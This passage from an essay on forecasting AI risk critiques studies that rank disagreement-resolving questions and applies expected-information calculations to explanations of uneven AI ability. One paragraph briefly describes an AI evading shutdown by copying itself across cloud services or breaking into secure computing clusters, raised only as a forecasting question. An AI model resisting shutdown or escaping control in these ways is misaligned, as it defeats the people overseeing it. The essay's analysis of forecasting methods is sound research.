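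McCaslin and colleagues averaged the ratings because an unusual opinion in a group of eight may represent a whole faction outside it. That is a fair argument, but averaging makes the ranking depend on who happened to be in the group. No two questions differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The question that later scored highest, at 6.34%, was about AI killing over a million people without an effective response. It had been eliminated in the quick first round and returned only because the researchers added it to a follow-up survey.

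The experts' ratings are even less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute warned in a comment on its summary of the study that only four to six experts had rated each question.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much their rankings depended on chance. They repeatedly drew eleven people at random from the eleven in a group, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again each time. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in roughly 75% of these draws. A question about AI regulation ranked above the next one on the list in only about half, so the order of those two was a matter of chance. Eleven people can identify a few good questions and many poor ones, but they can't put the rest in order.

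Resampling doesn't show whether people's answers reflect what they think. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant said that the two escalating disasters would raise the probability of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the starting estimate. People may also misjudge how they will react. The worried group didn't expect particular AI policies to matter much, yet several of its members became less worried during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

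Unclear wording adds to the problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the first study was unsure what the best crux meant by evading shutdown. It could mean that an AI spreads copies of itself across ordinary cloud services, or that it breaks into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two forecasters who read the question differently would seem to disagree about AI, even if they shared the same views about it.

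These weaknesses matter less when researchers use the measure only to choose which experiment to run. A mistake then costs money, but the experiment still produces real evidence.

### Expected information about a set of explanations

The institute's measure applies to a single event that will or won't happen. Explanations of uneven ability form a set, so the forecaster needs a probability for each of them. The uncertainty about which is right is their entropy:

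uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Four equally likely explanations give an uncertainty of 2 bits, as much as two coin tosses. The expected information from a question is then

expected information = uncertainty before the answer − average uncertainty after it

with each possible answer weighted by its probability. This is the same idea as value of information, which also equals the average fall in uncertainty.

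The table applies it to four questions from earlier. The probabilities of a yes are the author's own and only illustrate the method.

| Question | Verifiability | Data | Effort | Common curve | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the best agent do at least 15 points worse in invented languages than in Python? | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.12 bits |
| Will maintainers accept AI patches at least 10 points less often than human ones? | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 bits |
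| Will the best model do at least 15 points worse on judgment-heavy research tasks than on checkable ones? | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 bits |
| Will training with automatic checks beat training without them by at least 5 points? | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 bits |

Most of the probabilities come from the earlier examples, and the two new ones are in the data column. Models have plenty of merged patches to learn from, which suggests a small gap between AI and human patches (0.30). Few records exist of how researchers choose between plans, so a gap in research judgment is more likely (0.50).

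Each explanation must also mean the same thing in every row. Here the verifiability explanation means that practice carries over well to other work that a program can check, including new languages, but only partly to work that no program can check.

For the languages question, the calculation starts with the overall probability of a yes. With the four explanations equally likely, it is 0.3625, the average of the row. A yes would change their probabilities to 14%, 41%, 34% and 10%, in the order of the table, and leave 1.79 bits of uncertainty. A no would change them to 31%, 16%, 20% and 33%, and leave 1.93 bits. So

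expected information = 2 − (0.3625 × 1.79 + 0.6375 × 1.93) = 0.12 bits

That is 6% of the original uncertainty. It looks better than most scores in the institute's studies, but the probabilities are invented, so it doesn't show whether the question is good.

The patches question does worst because its four probabilities are so close together. It would do better if the table had a column for the tacit-knowledge explanation, which implied 0.6. The training question is useful only for separating verifiability from the other explanations, so it has no value once a forecaster has ruled verifiability out. It therefore makes sense to recalculate the table after each answer, before paying for the next test.

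### Four answers, starting from even odds

Suppose the answers are yes for languages, no for patches, yes for research tasks and yes for training. If the answers are independent under each explanation, a forecaster can multiply each explanation's initial probability by the probability of each of the four answers under that explanation, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| After the answer on | Verifiability | Data | Effort | Common curve |
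|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Languages: yes | 14% | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| Patches: no | 10% | 41% | 37% | 12% |
| Research tasks: yes | 15% | 52% | 28% | 4% |
| Training: yes | 31% | 43% | 23% | 4% |

The common-curve view is now unlikely, but the other three explanations are still plausible. Uncertainty has fallen only from 2 bits to 1.71. The answer on languages nearly halved the probability of the verifiability explanation, and the last answer then doubled it. A forecaster who ran only one of these two tests could reach a very different conclusion.

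### When one model answers several questions

The multiplication is wrong if the answers share a cause other than the explanations themselves. The answers to the questions on languages, patches and research tasks will probably all depend on whichever models lead in late 2028. A peculiar weakness in the best of those models could produce several yes answers at once.

For example, the common-curve view gives a yes a probability of 0.15 on languages and the same on research tasks. If the answers are independent, the probability of two yeses is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the leading company releases its model early, before finishing its broader training. In that case each yes has a probability of 0.8, and otherwise about 0.08. Each question still has a 0.15 chance of a yes overall, but the chance of two yeses is now about 0.07:

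0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.07

The data explanation gives two yeses a probability of 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) if the answers are independent under it. Two yeses would then favour the data explanation over the common-curve view by a factor of about 4. A forecaster who multiplied all the probabilities without accounting for the release would get a factor of 13.

McCaslin and colleagues dealt with dependence between questions by asking about combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters gave a probability for each of the 16 possible sets of answers to four questions, and estimated the probability of extinction for each set. If all four events happened, their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high. Multiplying the average increases from the separate ratings would give a factor of about 1,400, which clearly no one in the group believed. Dependence explains only part of the difference between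 the two figures, because a few extreme ratings inflated the separate averages and the two surveys combined people's answers differently.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't collect forecasts for combinations of questions, so their study can't show how much of the disagreement the best ten questions would remove together. Adding up the individual questions' percentages wouldn't show this either.

Asking about every combination of answers soon becomes tiring, because four questions and four explanations require 64 probabilities. Grouping the questions reduces the work, since only the three that depend on the leading models need joint forecasts. Their eight possible sets of answers require 32 probabilities. The training question uses an open model and known data, so its probabilities can probably be estimated separately and multiplied in.

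The organisers could also reduce the dependence by testing languages on one company's models and research tasks on another's, though a difference between companies might then look like a difference between tasks. Running the tests a year apart would help more if the leading models had changed by then. Adding more problems to each test would not help, because every problem would go to the same model.

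### Mixed explanations and "none of these"

Several predictors may matter at once, so the table may also need a column for a mixed explanation. Its probabilities shouldn't simply be averages of those for the pure explanations. For instance, if AI needs both examples and a check, lacking either is enough to cause a gap. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning didn't help with a kind of problem that the original training had hardly included.

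A forecaster who believes this might give the four questions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The chance of the four answers above would then be 0.15 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7), compared with 0.063 under the data explanation. The evidence would favour the mixed explanation by a factor of 2.4, but a forecaster whose table had no column for it would have credited data alone.

Like any other explanation, the mixed one needs its probabilities fixed before the tests. Each added mixture also takes some of the initial probability from the other explanations, so it is better to add one or two that somebody believes than to add every possible one.

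"None of these" covers any explanation not on the list, such as the tacit-knowledge and simulation-gap explanations here, or a cause that nobody has thought of. It doesn't imply any particular answer, so a forecaster might assume that each answer has a probability of 0.5 if "none of these" is true. If "none of these" starts at 10% and the four named explanations share the rest equally, the same four answers raise it to 16%.

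The data explanation did better than its rivals but still predicted poorly. Under it, this set of answers had a probability of 0.063, about the same as the chance of predicting four coin tosses correctly (0.0625). A table with no "none of these" column would not show this, because its percentages have to add up to 100 even if every explanation in it is poor.

The figure of 0.5 is a guess, and a lower number would be fairer if most questions of this kind had resolved as no in the past. Whatever the number, a rise in this column is a reason to look for another explanation, but it isn't evidence for any particular one.

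### What each test costs and who can influence it

Expected information doesn't measure how much a test costs, how clear its result will be, or how easily a company's training choices can change that result. The six main questions drafted so far differ greatly in these respects.

| Question | Main cost | What decides the result | Influence of companies' training choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented languages | designing three languages and testing them on programmers | hidden tests | moderate, through practice on other made-up languages |
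| Patches | about 600 hours of review, plus the human patches | maintainers' votes | strong, because good code is valuable |
| Research tasks | researchers' attempts and expert reviews | automatic tests and experts' votes | strong, because companies want to automate research |
| Private code | engineers who solve each problem beforehand | hidden tests | strong, because customers want it |
| Board games | preparing 1,200 positions | game engines, and judges for companies' statements | the question is about these choices |
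| Training with and without checks | about $23,000 of computing | automatic tests | almost none |

The research question is probably the most expensive. If each of its 300 tasks takes a researcher an eight-hour day, the human attempts take 2,400 hours. For the judgment-heavy half, three experts have to review answers from the researcher, the 2026 model and at least three newer models. That makes 2,250 verdicts, or another 750 hours at 20 minutes each. At $100 an hour, the total is about $315,000, compared with about $60,000 for reviewing the patches.

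The expensive questions need human judges. The cheaper ones give clearer results but cover less of the real unevenness. For example, no answer about Othello or a small language model will show directly whether AI can choose a good research project.

Each of the six questions is meant to hold the problem, the task's starting score or the training data constant. Five are about differences, and the private-code question is about whether a score exceeds a set threshold. Nearly all depend on someone independent being willing to run the test. Hidden training makes "no" more likely in the questions on languages, patches and research tasks, but makes "yes" more likely in the private-code question.

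A question that resolves as void provides no information, so the chance that somebody runs the test matters as much as the test's design. If voids are equally likely under every explanation, a question's expected information is the amount expected from an answer multiplied by the chance of getting one. With an even chance that an organisation tests invented languages, the expected information from that question falls from 0.12 bits to 0.06. A research group that can pay for the training experiment might be 90% sure of finishing it, which would leave that question with 0.10 bits.

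On these numbers, someone with a small budget should start with the training experiment, which also depends least on companies' decisions. The invented-languages test would be the best addition. The two tests separate different explanations and depend on different models, and together they would provide about 0.23 bits if both produced an answer, almost the sum of their separate values. Someone with several hundred thousand dollars could add the research tasks. The patches question should come last if only these four explanations are serious candidates, but it would rank higher for anyone who also considers tacit knowledge a serious explanation.
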